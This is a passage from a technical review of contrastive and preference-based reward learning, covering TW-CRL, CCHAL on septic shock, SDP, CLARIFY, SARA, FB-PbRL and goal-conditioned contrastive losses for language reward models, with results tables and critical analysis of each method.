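The policy can still learn to avoid the mistake. Reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow, and the labels from step 2 to step 10 add up to about −4.9. A robot in a real trap can't escape those penalties, so after enough training the push that caused them also gets a low value. But carrying information back from the end of an episode is the slow part of learning from sparse rewards, and TW-CRL is supposed to speed up that part. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a penalty 250 steps after a mistake counts for only 8% of its size.

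Some traps are easier to learn because the robot stays in one place after entering them. If the robot entered a trap at step 2 and its state never changed again, regression would average all nine labels and give that state a reward of about −0.55. This probably helps in mazes, where a trapped agent stops moving.

The weights in the actual maze experiments were even more concentrated. Li and colleagues list α = 2 and T = 300 for all three mazes. If t counts single steps, the formula gives 0.01 at step 295, 0.52 at step 297 and nearly 1 from step 298, so almost every label before the last few states is zero. The reward model then learns little more than where successful and failed trajectories end. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because early states that have little to do with the outcome are neither rewarded nor punished. The policy is then free to find routes that no demonstration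 contained, and in one maze it found a shortcut through a gap in a wall.

Some failed runs don't end in a trap. If a robot runs out of time just short of the goal, its last states are nearly ideal, but TW-CRL still labels them close to −1. Li and colleagues accept this, treating the final state of a failure as a sign of a region that weaker policies rarely escape, even if a strong policy could. Successful runs have the reverse problem, because a late mistake that didn't affect the outcome gets a high reward, much like a flawed step in a mathematical solution that reaches the correct answer.

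### Results in eight environments

Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with six other methods. GAIL, AIRL, MaxEnt and MERIT learn rewards from successful demonstrations. ICRL can also use imperfect demonstrations, and SASR adjusts the reward according to past successes and failures. The table gives the average final return over five training runs, with the standard deviation. A higher return is better.

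| Environment | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 273.1 ± 1.2 | 208.2 ± 17.8 (AIRL) |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253.1 ± 9.5 | 196.3 ± 32.9 (SASR) |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 201.3 ± 7.5 | 113.9 ± 50.3 (GAIL) |
| MountainCar | 94.2 ± 0.1 | 94.0 ± 0.1 (SASR) |
| HumanStand (thousands) | 144.7 ± 1.1 | 135.4 ± 3.4 (MERIT) |
| Ant (hundreds) | 24.3 ± 0.1 | 18.7 ± 1.4 (AIRL) |
| PandaReach | −5.98 ± 0.55 | −5.97 ± 2.28 (MaxEnt) |
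| PandaPush | −34.9 ± 6.6 | −76.1 ± 14.6 (MERIT) |

The largest relative gains were in TrapMaze-v2 and PandaPush, where a policy can make mistakes it can't undo. On PandaReach, where a robot arm only has to reach a point, TW-CRL practically tied with MaxEnt, which doesn't learn from failed runs. Li and colleagues built the two trap mazes themselves, so the mazes are favourable tests. PandaPush was also simplified, because the object always started in the same place and the policy had already learned to copy successful demonstrations.

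Access to failed runs alone doesn't explain the results. SASR also uses them, but it scored 64 in TrapMaze-v2, well below GAIL, which uses none. The reward also has to use failures in a way that helps the agent navigate the maze.

In another test, Li and colleagues gave demonstrations with the goal in one cell of TrapMaze-v1, then moved the goal. TW-CRL's return fell from 253 to 240 when the goal could be in any of three cells, and to 221 when it could be in any cell. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm that TW-CRL builds on, scored about 168 in both harder settings without any demonstrations. It beat every method tested except TW-CRL, so rewards learned from demonstrations with the goal in one place can be worse than no demonstrations.

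The ablations come closer to isolating the effect of the contrast. When Li and colleagues replaced the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1 in both trap mazes, the policy learned more slowly and reached lower returns, especially in TrapMaze-v2. A likely reason is that constant labels assign −1 to the first corridor of the maze in every failure, although successful trajectories go through it too. Training on only successes or only failures was also slower and ended with slightly lower returns than training on both, but either was still better than TD3 alone. The gap was again wider in TrapMaze-v2. Li and colleagues report these results only as curves that stop before training fully converges, so the evidence is stronger for faster learning than for a better final policy.

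TW-CRL also needs tuning for each task, with α ranging from 0.1 to 2 across the eight environments. Li and colleagues caution that the method doesn't easily suit repetitive movements, such as running, where a late step is no closer to a goal than an early one.

### Pairing good and bad patient courses

The medical method in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation by Md Mirajul Islam, does use pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss. The method, CCHAL (Critical Contrast Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning), is designed to help prevent septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. The data are hospital records from three sources, each with between 1,863 and 4,094 shock cases and an equal number of cases without shock.

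Unlike failures in a maze, these failures started from different positions. Islam divides the patients into those at risk of shock before treatment and those not at risk, then divides each group by outcome. But the loss also pairs patients across the risk groups. Suppose that 30 of 40 good courses belong to low-risk patients and 45 of 60 bad courses to high-risk patients. Of the 2,400 pairs, 1,350 pair a low-risk patient who stayed well with a high-risk patient who went into shock. Only 150 pair a high-risk patient who recovered with a low-risk patient who deteriorated. Initial severity is then a nuisance feature, because the reward model can order most of the pairs correctly by giving a higher reward to patients who were healthier at the start, whatever their clinicians did.

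The outcome label makes this problem worse. A visit could count as septic shock because of persistently low blood pressure or because clinicians gave a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The label therefore partly records a treatment that clinicians give to very sick patients.

CCHAL's weights address severity only in part. For each step of a high-risk patient who recovered, the program finds the 15 most similar moments among patients in the same group and estimates how often clinicians chose the same treatment there. The more usual the treatment, the more the step counts in the patient's total reward. The program weights steps in the other three groups the same way. This prevents it from judging a treatment for a very sick patient by what clinicians do for healthier ones, but the loss still includes all the pairs of patients from different risk groups. Pairing patients only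 within their risk group would remove those pairs, leaving 900 in the example, though patients within a group would still differ in severity.

CCHAL compares recovered patients with shock patients who had the same initial risk, but not in the Bradley-Terry loss. It looks for moments when clinicians treated the two groups differently and gives those moments more weight when it trains the policy to imitate clinicians.

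Each step also has a credit weight, which divides the blame among steps regardless of when they happened. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar inputs similar values, estimates the quality of every combination of patient state and treatment. The estimates for a course must average roughly to its overall quality score. An early mistake can get a low score if it also occurs in other bad courses, but so can a step where the patient has very low blood pressure, even if the treatment was right. In bad courses, the formula multiplies each step by its quality estimate, so the steps that look worst oddly count for less.

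Islam tested how well the resulting policy predicted clinicians' actions in held-out records. Removing the bad courses from the reward loss lowered the Jaccard score, the overlap between predicted and actual actions, from 0.794 to 0.540 on the Mayo Clinic data, from 0.605 to 0.468 on data from the Christiana hospitals and from 0.890 to 0.776 on the public MIMIC-III data. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the policy ranks the possible actions, fell much less on the first two datasets, from 0.670 to 0.655 and from 0.693 to 0.679.

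These gains are hard to credit to the contrast alone. Removing either the credit weights or the matched comparison lowered the Jaccard score by about as much as removing the bad courses did. THEMES, which CCHAL extends, has none of these three parts, yet it scored 0.744 on the Mayo data, higher than all three reduced versions.

Predicting what clinicians did is also a weak test for confounding by severity, because clinicians respond to how ill a patient is. In one case from the Christiana data, the policy recommended a first treatment 65 minutes after arrival, while the clinicians began at 486 minutes. Islam presents this as a faster response to abnormal vital signs, but it's impossible to tell from the records whether the patient would have benefited from treatment seven hours earlier.

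## Getting more from a small set of preferences in control tasks

Nobody can check automatically whether a simulated robot walks well, so people have to compare clips of it. The methods below use contrastive training or a supply of bad examples to learn more from a few hundred of those comparisons.

### Bad examples before the first question

Bad behaviour is easy to collect. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) let a robot act at random for 50,000 steps and label every step with the lowest reward the task allows, which is zero in their tasks. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), first trains the reward model to predict these labels with a squared-error loss. The policy then trains briefly on the same data and acts in the environment, so the first clips that people compare show something other than random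 movement. After that, training continues with an ordinary preference-learning algorithm, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss.

The pre-training data contain only negatives. A reward of zero everywhere fits them perfectly, so the model still has to learn what good behaviour is from the preferences. But the random steps do matter, since the final policies were significantly worse when Muslimani and Taylor replaced those steps with random numbers, also labelled zero.

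SDP was tested with four preference-learning algorithms (PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and MRN) on nine simulated tasks. In four, a robot walks, runs or balances a pole, and in the other five, a robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, and the number of comparisons ranged from 48 for balancing the pole to 7,500 for hammering a nail. SDP significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. With 100 comparisons on Walker-walk, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, SDP raised PEBBLE's score from 174 to 490 out of 1,000. On Cheetah-run, with 200 comparisons, SDP didn't significantly raise the final score of any of the four algorithms. The algorithms without SDP also received the random data, so extra data alone doesn't explain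 the gains.

Sixteen people then supplied preferences for PEBBLE with and without SDP on two tasks that involve swinging up a pole, making 40 or 48 comparisons per run. SDP again led to significantly faster learning or better final policies. This check is useful because fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed included tests with anyone but the authors.

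### Good steps in poor trajectories

SDP labels every step from a random policy with zero reward, which assumes that such a policy never earns any. On Cheetah-run this is nearly true, since no random step had a true reward above 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Walker-walk the highest was 0.29. But on Quadruped-walk some random steps earned up to 0.9997, and SDP still labelled them zero. TW-CRL can partly offset such a mistake if the same state also appears in successful runs, but SDP's pre-training data contains no successful runs.

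Later feedback can correct the error because the zero labels only determine where the reward model starts. If a person prefers a clip with many of the undervalued steps, the Bradley-Terry loss raises those steps' scores. However, SDP deliberately moves the questions away from the random data, so people rarely see the mislabelled steps. The correction has to come from similar steps in other clips.

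Changes to the reward model also have to reach the policy, which keeps training on stored experience. The four algorithms therefore relabel all stored steps whenever the reward model changes. When Muslimani and Taylor left the stored zero rewards in place, performance on Walker-walk got worse. With relabelling, SDP raised PEBBLE's score even on Quadruped-walk, from 350 to 753 with 500 comparisons.

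Feedback did not prevent SDP from failing on Cheetah-run when its "bad" data came from a fully trained policy. Data from partly trained policies for a related task worked better. For example, recordings of a robot still learning to stand helped another learn to walk about as much as random movement did. Nobody has to compare the recordings, but someone still has to judge that they are poor for the new task.

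### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

A comparison is wasted if the two clips are too similar to judge. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, address this for a fixed set of recordings, where people may skip a pair. Their method starts with 50 random pairs and uses both the answers and the skips to train an encoder, which turns each clip into a vector. With $d$ for the distance between two vectors, the ambiguity loss is

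$$\mathcal{L}_{amb} = \underset{\text{skipped pairs}}{\text{mean}}\, d(z_0, z_1) \;-\; \underset{\text{answered pairs}}{\text{mean}}\, d(z_0, z_1).$$

It moves clips apart if people could tell them apart, but ignores which clip they preferred. The quadrilateral loss does use the preferences. It takes two answered pairs, $(z^+, z^-)$ and $(z'^+, z'^-)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{quad} = d(z^+, z'^+) + d(z^-, z'^-) - d(z^+, z'^-) - d(z'^+, z^-).$$

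A contrastive loss can compare two preference pairs at a time. It pulls the two preferred trajectories together and the two rejected ones together, and pushes each preferred trajectory away from the other pair's rejected one. A hundred labelled pairs give 4,950 such combinations, but these still come from only a hundred judgements.

Some combinations are misleading. Suppose the clips in one pair have returns of 90 and 80, and those in another have 30 and 20. The loss pulls the 30 towards the 90 and away from the 80, although 30 is closer to 80. Over many pairs this should mostly even out, because better clips are preferred more often. In a test on 1,000 random numbers, the loss arranged them smoothly from high to low.

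Swapping all the winners and losers would leave both losses unchanged, so the embedding can't show which end is good. This doesn't matter because CLARIFY trains its reward model separately with the Bradley-Terry loss and uses the embedding only to choose the next pairs. It uses earlier answers to estimate the distances at which people can usually decide, and favours pairs at those distances. Among these, it picks the pairs on which three reward models disagree most.

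Choosing pairs by disagreement alone is a poor way to find ones that people can judge. OPRL, an earlier method, does this, and a simulated teacher could judge only 32% of its pairs for turning a dial and 13% for hammering, compared with 76% and 63% of CLARIFY's pairs. The teacher skipped a pair if the two clips' returns differed by less than half of an average clip's return.

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY on seven robot-arm tasks with 1,000 comparisons each, Cheetah-run with 500 and Walker-walk with 200. Its average score was higher than those of five other methods on all nine tasks, and on eight of the nine when the teacher skipped more pairs. Its lead varied a lot between tasks. In the dial task, its policies succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for OPRL. In the peg insertion task, they succeeded 24.3% of the time, compared with 22.0% for OPRL, a difference small enough to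 be noise.

Picking only the clearest pairs, instead of CLARIFY's mixture, lowered success to 61.3% in the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% in a sweeping task, probably because the pairs became too similar to one another. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that fairly close pairs are the most informative about reward differences.

It is less clear how many labels CLARIFY saves. With 100 comparisons it reached 59.5% in the dial task, and the paper compares this with 57.3% for a plain reward model with 1,000. But the main results give 14.5% for the plain model and 57.3% for OPRL, so the paper may have named the wrong baseline.

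Mu and colleagues also labelled pairs themselves, 100 per run in three runs of Walker-walk. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of OPRL's. Their answers agreed with the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL, and the resulting policies scored 421 and 266 respectively. Choosing better pairs therefore also reduced the number of wrong labels.

CLARIFY's advantage over OPRL disappeared in a later study by Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They gave each method 2,000 preference comparisons on 16 tasks, using recordings from undirected exploration, and CLARIFY averaged slightly less than OPRL in all four groups of tasks. On the Walker tasks both averaged about 250 out of 1,000, so the quality of the recordings probably limited their scores more than the choice of pairs did.

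### Rewarding similarity to the preferred set

People label some pairs wrongly even when the pairs are well chosen. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of around 25% among human labellers. Its method, SARA, puts all preferred clips in one set and all rejected clips in another, and discards the record of which clips were compared with each other.

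One transformer network turns each clip into a vector. SARA then splits each set randomly into halves, and a second transformer summarises each half as a single vector. A contrastive loss of the InfoNCE type pulls the two preferred halves together and pushes them away from the rejected halves, with new random halves in every round of training. Afterwards SARA encodes the whole preferred set as one fixed vector $z_p^*$. The reward at step t is the cosine similarity

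$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*),$$

where $z_t$ encodes the trajectory up to that step. Language-model researchers have also built rewards from similarity to a goal vector.

Rajaram and colleagues used 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per dataset and flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss, and with a version of it that ignores the highest-loss pairs, up to 30% of the total. They also compared it with DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. The table shows policy scores from the published results, averaged over six datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning.

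| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | Same, ignoring high-loss pairs | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

SARA and Preference Transformer are practically tied with up to 10% of labels flipped. SARA's advantage appears at 20%, but it isn't uniform. At 40%, SARA had the lowest score of the four methods on one of the two kitchen datasets.

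Policy scores on D4RL, however, are weak evidence that learned rewards are accurate, because policies trained on D4RL can do well even with wrong rewards. Mu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues mainly used other benchmarks for this reason. In SARA's results on one Walker2d dataset with 40% of labels flipped, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.14 with the true rewards, yet policies trained with them scored 93.7, compared with 107.6 for policies trained with the true rewards.

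The correlations are therefore more informative than the scores. SARA's rewards correlated better with the true rewards than those of either version of Preference Transformer in all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. On the same Walker2d dataset, SARA's correlation fell from 0.84 with the original labels to 0.81 at a 20% error rate and 0.51 at 40%. On other datasets, it was close to zero or varied widely between training runs.

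### Why a set tolerates wrong labels

A simplified version of SARA, with a plain average in place of the second transformer, shows why random errors do limited damage. Let $\mu^+$ be the average vector of the truly better clips and $\mu^-$ that of the worse ones. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the preferred set contains some bad clips and the rejected set some good ones. The difference between the two set averages becomes

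$$\big[(1-e)\mu^+ + e\mu^-\big] - \big[e\mu^+ + (1-e)\mu^-\big] = (1-2e)(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The difference keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its original length at an error rate of 20%, and to 20% of that length at an error rate of 40%. With a few hundred clips, it should still stand out from the variation between clips at 60% of its length, but may not at 20%. This fits SARA's scores, which are stable up to an error rate of 20% and drop at 40%.

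The Bradley-Terry loss can also tolerate some random errors. With unlimited data, correct labels would outweigh wrong ones as long as fewer than half were wrong. But a flexible network can memorise a few hundred pairs, including the wrong ones. If the model correctly scores one clip 4 points above another and the label is flipped, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.98 instead of 0.02. SARA's reshuffled halves make single labels harder to memorise. Its second transformer can also give less weight to clips that don't resemble the rest of their set. In a plot of the vectors for one Hopper dataset, the preferred clips with a low true reward lay far from $z_p^*$.

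To test how much the sets matter, Rajaram and colleagues contrasted individual clips instead, then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to the clips' vectors. With 20% of labels flipped, this lowered the score from 82.9 to 64.2 on the mixed-quality Hopper data and from 76.3 to 57.2 on the mixed-quality Walker2d data. It made little difference on two datasets with many expert recordings. The test changes both the encoding and the reward loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the sets. Splitting each set into 16 parts instead of two comes closer to isolating it, and with no flipped labels this lowered the score on the same Hopper data from 84.7 to 76.8.

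None of this protects against errors that labellers share. If they all mistake a slow, upright gait for a good one, the average will favour that gait, and collecting more labels won't correct the error.

### The cost for new strategies

SARA gives its highest reward to behaviour that matches the summary of past good behaviour, so a policy can't get more reward by improving on it. Suppose a mediocre version of the usual gait has a vector 30° from $z_p^*$, and a faster gait unlike any recording has one at 60°. Their rewards are 0.87 and 0.50, so the policy learns the mediocre gait. A reward trained with the Bradley-Terry loss isn't designed to be highest for past behaviour, so T-REX's policies could sometimes outperform the best demonstration.

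The D4RL experiments can barely show this drawback, because the offline algorithm keeps the policy close to recorded actions. On the Hopper data with many expert recordings and no flipped labels, SARA scored 80.5, Preference Transformer 89.6 and DPPO 108.1. This may be a sign of the drawback, but SARA's scores varied so much between runs that the gap could be due to chance. Rajaram and colleagues accept that Bradley-Terry rewards may do better with accurate labels and present SARA as the more consistent choice when labels are poor.

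Rewarding distance from the rejected set instead of similarity to the preferred one worked about as well on the mixed-quality Hopper data (83.9 against 84.7). This reward wouldn't penalise a new strategy just for being new, but it would also reward failures unlike those in the rejected set.

### How much the contrast contributes

Yang and colleagues' own method, FB-PbRL, learns about the environment before it uses any preferences. From recordings without rewards, it learns a vector $B(s)$ for each state and a whole family of policies, one for every task vector z. These "forward-backward" representations predict which states each policy will visit later. The preferences then only have to select z, by a contrastive loss:

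$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z, z^+)}}{e^{\cos(z, z^+)} + e^{\cos(z, z^-)}},$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the averages of $B(s)$ over the preferred and rejected clips. Yang and colleagues describe this as doing without a reward model. But they also derive the loss from the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of the entries of $B(s)$, so z in effect defines a simple reward model. The cosines also limit the damage from overconfidence, because the gap between two clips can't exceed 2 and training can't keep widening it.

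One ablation keeps the pre-training but replaces the contrastive step with a separately trained Bradley-Terry reward model. The table gives average scores with 2,000 comparisons.

| Tasks | Best earlier method | Pre-training with a separate reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

On the Cheetah and Walker tasks, most of the gain over earlier methods remained without the contrastive step, which added another 16% to 27% across the three groups. (For Walker, the ablation lists FB-PbRL at 795 instead of the 763 in the main results.) Since the two losses are closely related, the benefit probably comes from where the loss acts. In FB-PbRL, the preferences also reshape the state vectors, which doesn't happen with the separate reward model.

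Including the contrastive loss mattered more than its exact weight. On Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, every nonzero weight that Yang and colleagues tried did better than a weight of zero, and a weight of 100 gave the highest and most stable scores.

FB-PbRL also performed well with few labels and with wrong ones. On the Quadruped tasks, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%, and with 20% of labels flipped it still beat the best earlier method. Choosing a task vector of a few hundred numbers takes less data than training a full reward network.

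The method did much worse when the preferences affected only the choice of z and not the state vectors. On four tasks that involve moving a point to a corner, this version averaged 69, compared with 338 for OPRL and 571 for the full method. For the corner that the point rarely reached in the recordings, even the full method scored only 6.

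## Contrastive losses on the hidden states of language reward models

In the control tasks, preferences helped FB-PbRL more when they could reshape its state vectors than when they only selected a reward. Language reward models also have internal vectors, called hidden states. Such a model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, the reward head. The language model computes a hidden state for each token of a response, based on that token and all the text before it. The reward head then computes the score from the last token's hidden state. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this score, so it does little to constrain the hidden states earlier in the response.

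*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) adds a contrastive loss on hidden states throughout the response. This loss needs only the preference labels that the Bradley-Terry loss already uses.

### One positive and one negative pair of tokens

For each preference label, the method draws four tokens at random. The positive pair is an earlier and a later token from the preferred response. The negative pair is another token from the preferred response and one from the dispreferred response, both from any position. In the paper's illustration, "ten" and the later word "subtract" in the preferred answer form a positive pair, and "add" in the dispreferred answer is the negative.

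Cosine similarity compares the hidden states in each pair. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Write $c^+$ for the cosine of the positive pair and $c^-$ for that of the negative pair. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = -\log \sigma(c^+) - \log\big(1-\sigma(c^-)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{con}.$$

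This is the binary classification form of contrastive loss, with cosines in place of scores. The paper omits the minus signs from the contrastive term. Minimising the term as printed would push good tokens apart and pull good and bad tokens together.

Suppose the cosine is 0.6 for the positive pair and 0.2 for the negative pair. The positive pair contributes −log σ(0.6), or 0.44, and the negative pair contributes −log(1 − σ(0.2)), or 0.80, so the contrastive part is 1.24. Nath and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so this part adds 0.62 to the loss. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the Bradley-Terry part is 0.37 and the whole loss is 0.99. Moving the cosines to 0.8 and −0.4 would lower the contrastive part from 1.24 to 0.88. Its minimum is 0.63, when the cosines are 1 and −1.

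### Telling correct solutions from wrong ones

The main experiments were in mathematics, where the labels came from checking final answers rather than from human judges. From an open dataset of 1.8 million solutions by the language model Mixtral-8x7B, Nath and colleagues built 257,584 pairs over 12,518 problems, each pairing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. They trained two reward models on these pairs, one with the Bradley-Terry loss alone and one with the contrastive loss added. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model that solves problems by writing Python.

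They then scored one solution per test problem and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The problems in GSM8k and MATH resemble the training problems, and the other five benchmarks test generalisation. The last two columns show variants that used different goals, where the goal is the second token of each pair. One variant took the goals from arbitrary responses. The other averaged the good goals in each training batch into one vector and the bad goals into another.

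| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry only | With contrast | Goals from arbitrary responses | Batch-averaged goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.835 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 | 0.707 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 | 0.851 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.765 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 | 0.839 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.773 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 | 0.863 |

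The contrast helped on all seven benchmarks. Since both reward models had the same labels, the gain comes from using those labels differently.

The contrastive loss also improved the ranking of solutions to the same problem. The accuracy of the highest-scoring solution out of 50 rose from 80.8% to 84.6% on GSM8k and from 43.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The gain in AUROC doesn't show this by itself, because AUROC here compares solutions to different problems. The Bradley-Terry loss lets the overall level of the scores vary between problems, so the contrastive loss could have raised AUROC just by making those levels more similar.

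The ordinary reward model was a weak baseline, though. On MATH, 40.2% of the 50 solutions were correct, so the solution it scored highest was only slightly more likely to be correct than a random pick. A stronger baseline might have left less room for improvement.

Nath and colleagues also scored partial solutions at every tenth of the full length. The contrastive model separated correct from wrong attempts better at most points, and its AUROC rose more steadily as the solution went on. Tokens from the middle of a response seem to matter most on hard problems. When the contrastive loss used only tokens from the last tenth of each response, AUROC fell to 0.643 on MATH, but it hardly changed on MAWPS and SVAMP.

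The gain was smaller on ordinary conversation. With human preferences from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, the contrastive loss raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.2% to 70.5%. That is about 200 more pairs ranked correctly in a test set of about 8,550.

### Whether the similarity is a Q-function

Nath and colleagues interpret the similarity between a token's hidden state and a goal as an approximate Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. If the interpretation is right, the reward model could estimate at any token how likely the response is to turn out well.

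The idea comes from Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a given goal state, such as a position in a maze. Their positive pairs match a state and action with a state that the agent reached later, where nearer states are more likely to be drawn. For the negatives, they match the same state and action with a future state from a random point in the data. A score f, the inner product of two learned vectors, has to tell the positives from the negatives. The best possible score is

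$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

The numerator is the discounted probability of being at goal g some time after taking action a in state s. It equals the Q-function when the reward is the chance of reaching the goal at the next step. The denominator is how often g occurs among all future states. Suppose a robot is in a certain doorway in 2% of all future states, but in 6% of those that follow a left turn. The score for turning left is then log 3, or about 1.10. For a fixed goal, the denominator is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest Q-value.

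When the negatives come from dispreferred responses, the denominator becomes the probability of the goal token's hidden state in a wrong answer to the same problem. That probability depends on the problem and on the mistakes people or models tend to make on it, so scores for different problems are no longer proportional to one Q-function. The numerator changes too, because every positive pair comes from a successful response. None starts from a step that later led to failure, so the numerator can't be the chance of success after an uncertain step. Nath and colleagues also draw the later token uniformly, without favouring nearer ones, so the numerator isn't the discounted probability in Eysenbach and colleagues' result.

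The similarity could still track success for a different reason. Suppose an opening occurs in 30% of the correct solutions to a problem and 10% of the wrong ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, 75% of the solutions with this opening are correct. A network that learns how much more common each opening is among good solutions than bad ones can therefore rank openings by their chance of success. An ordinary classifier makes the same estimate, which doesn't depend on the Q-function theorem. The estimate is also for the system that wrote the training solutions, and the policy's chance of success after the same opening may differ.

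The two variants in the table support this simpler explanation. The variant that takes goals from arbitrary responses is the closest to using the negatives in Eysenbach and colleagues' proof. Its average AUROC over the seven benchmarks was 0.751, below the ordinary reward model's 0.772. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this variant's positive goals were also random. If they were, it is a less direct test.) The batch-averaged variant, which contrasts each token with an average good goal and an average bad one, averaged 0.805. The main version averaged 0.819, so the batch-averaged variant achieved about 70% of its improvement over the ordinary reward model.

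In the main version, the tokens of a positive pair always come from the same response, while those of a negative pair come from different responses. The network could therefore lower its loss by recognising that two tokens belong to the same text, whether or not the text is correct. Using batch averages over many problems removes most of this cue, and most of the improvement remained.

The cosine also limits the score's range. Eysenbach and colleagues' score can take any value, but a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its sigmoid lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the doorway's score of 1.10 is out of range. In the example of the openings, the best cosine would be 1 whether the chance of success was 75% or 99%, so the similarity can't serve as a probability. Many contrastive losses avoid this by dividing the cosine by a small temperature, but Nath and colleagues apply the sigmoid to the cosine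 directly. One benefit of the limited range is that the contrastive term can't grow indefinitely, much as the cosines in FB-PbRL limit overconfidence.

Using the similarity also requires a goal, but the response being judged has no known good ending. Nath and colleagues average the final hidden states of all preferred responses in the training data and use this vector as the goal for every problem, although training never compares a token with it. *PRTS* (2026), which applies contrastive reinforcement learning to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, addresses a related mismatch. The standard loss assumes one positive per goal, but a batch can contain many because many trajectories share the same instruction as their goal. *PRTS* therefore rewrites the loss to allow several positives and weights them by time.

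In practice, the similarity to the average goal hardly differs from the reward itself. For unfinished GSM8k solutions, the correlation between the two was at least 0.98 at every length tested, because the reward head was linear and read the same hidden state. Replacing the linear head with a small neural network lowered the correlation to between 0.87 and 0.92, and the average AUROC from 0.819 to 0.808.

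### Discarding solutions before they are finished

If the similarity falls when a solution goes wrong, a system can stop writing that solution and save compute. Nath and colleagues tested this on 50 existing solutions per problem. They discarded every solution in which any token had a similarity below zero, then took the most common answer among the rest.

| | Majority of all 50 | Majority after filtering | Correct among all 50 | Correct after filtering | Discarded |
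|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 84.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% | 84.0% | 35.9% |
| MATH | 55.6% | 59.6% | 40.2% | 52.0% | 65.6% |

On MATH, stopping each discarded solution at its first negative value would have saved 55.6% of the tokens. But the filter also discarded about 55% of the correct solutions. Of 50 solutions to a typical problem, about 20 were correct, and the filter kept about 17, of which about 9 (52%) were correct. This rough estimate treats the averages as if they applied to every problem. The majority vote still improved because the filter discarded about 72% of the wrong solutions. On GSM8k, the same calculation gives a loss of 28% of the correct solutions and 59% of the wrong ones.

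The rule itself may cause part of the imprecision, because one low value anywhere discards a solution, which gives a long solution more chances to fail by accident than a short one. Nath and colleagues show examples where the similarity drops exactly at the mistake, such as a needless multiplication in a problem about the price of donuts. In other examples, it rises and falls without showing where the error is.

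The choice of goal also affected filtering. Building the average from random tokens in the preferred responses instead of the last ones lowered accuracy on MATH from 59.6% to 57.3%. Mixing in wrong solutions also made the filter worse.

The reward score works just as well as the filter for accuracy alone. A vote among the five solutions with the highest final scores from the contrastive reward model gave 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8k. The same procedure with the ordinary reward model gave 54.0% and 84.3%. The filter's advantage is therefore that it can save tokens, since ranking by final score requires completing all 50 solutions.

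The goal vector can also steer a language model as it writes. Nath and colleagues averaged the hidden states of 20 highly rated responses and favoured continuations close to that average. The comparison method scored continuations by the language model's own confidence. GPT-4 judged the goal-vector responses more helpful in 54.8% of cases and more complex in 60.8%. The comparison didn't include an ordinary reward model, so the test doesn't separate the effect of contrastive training from the benefit of having any reward model.

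### Training a policy on the contrastive reward

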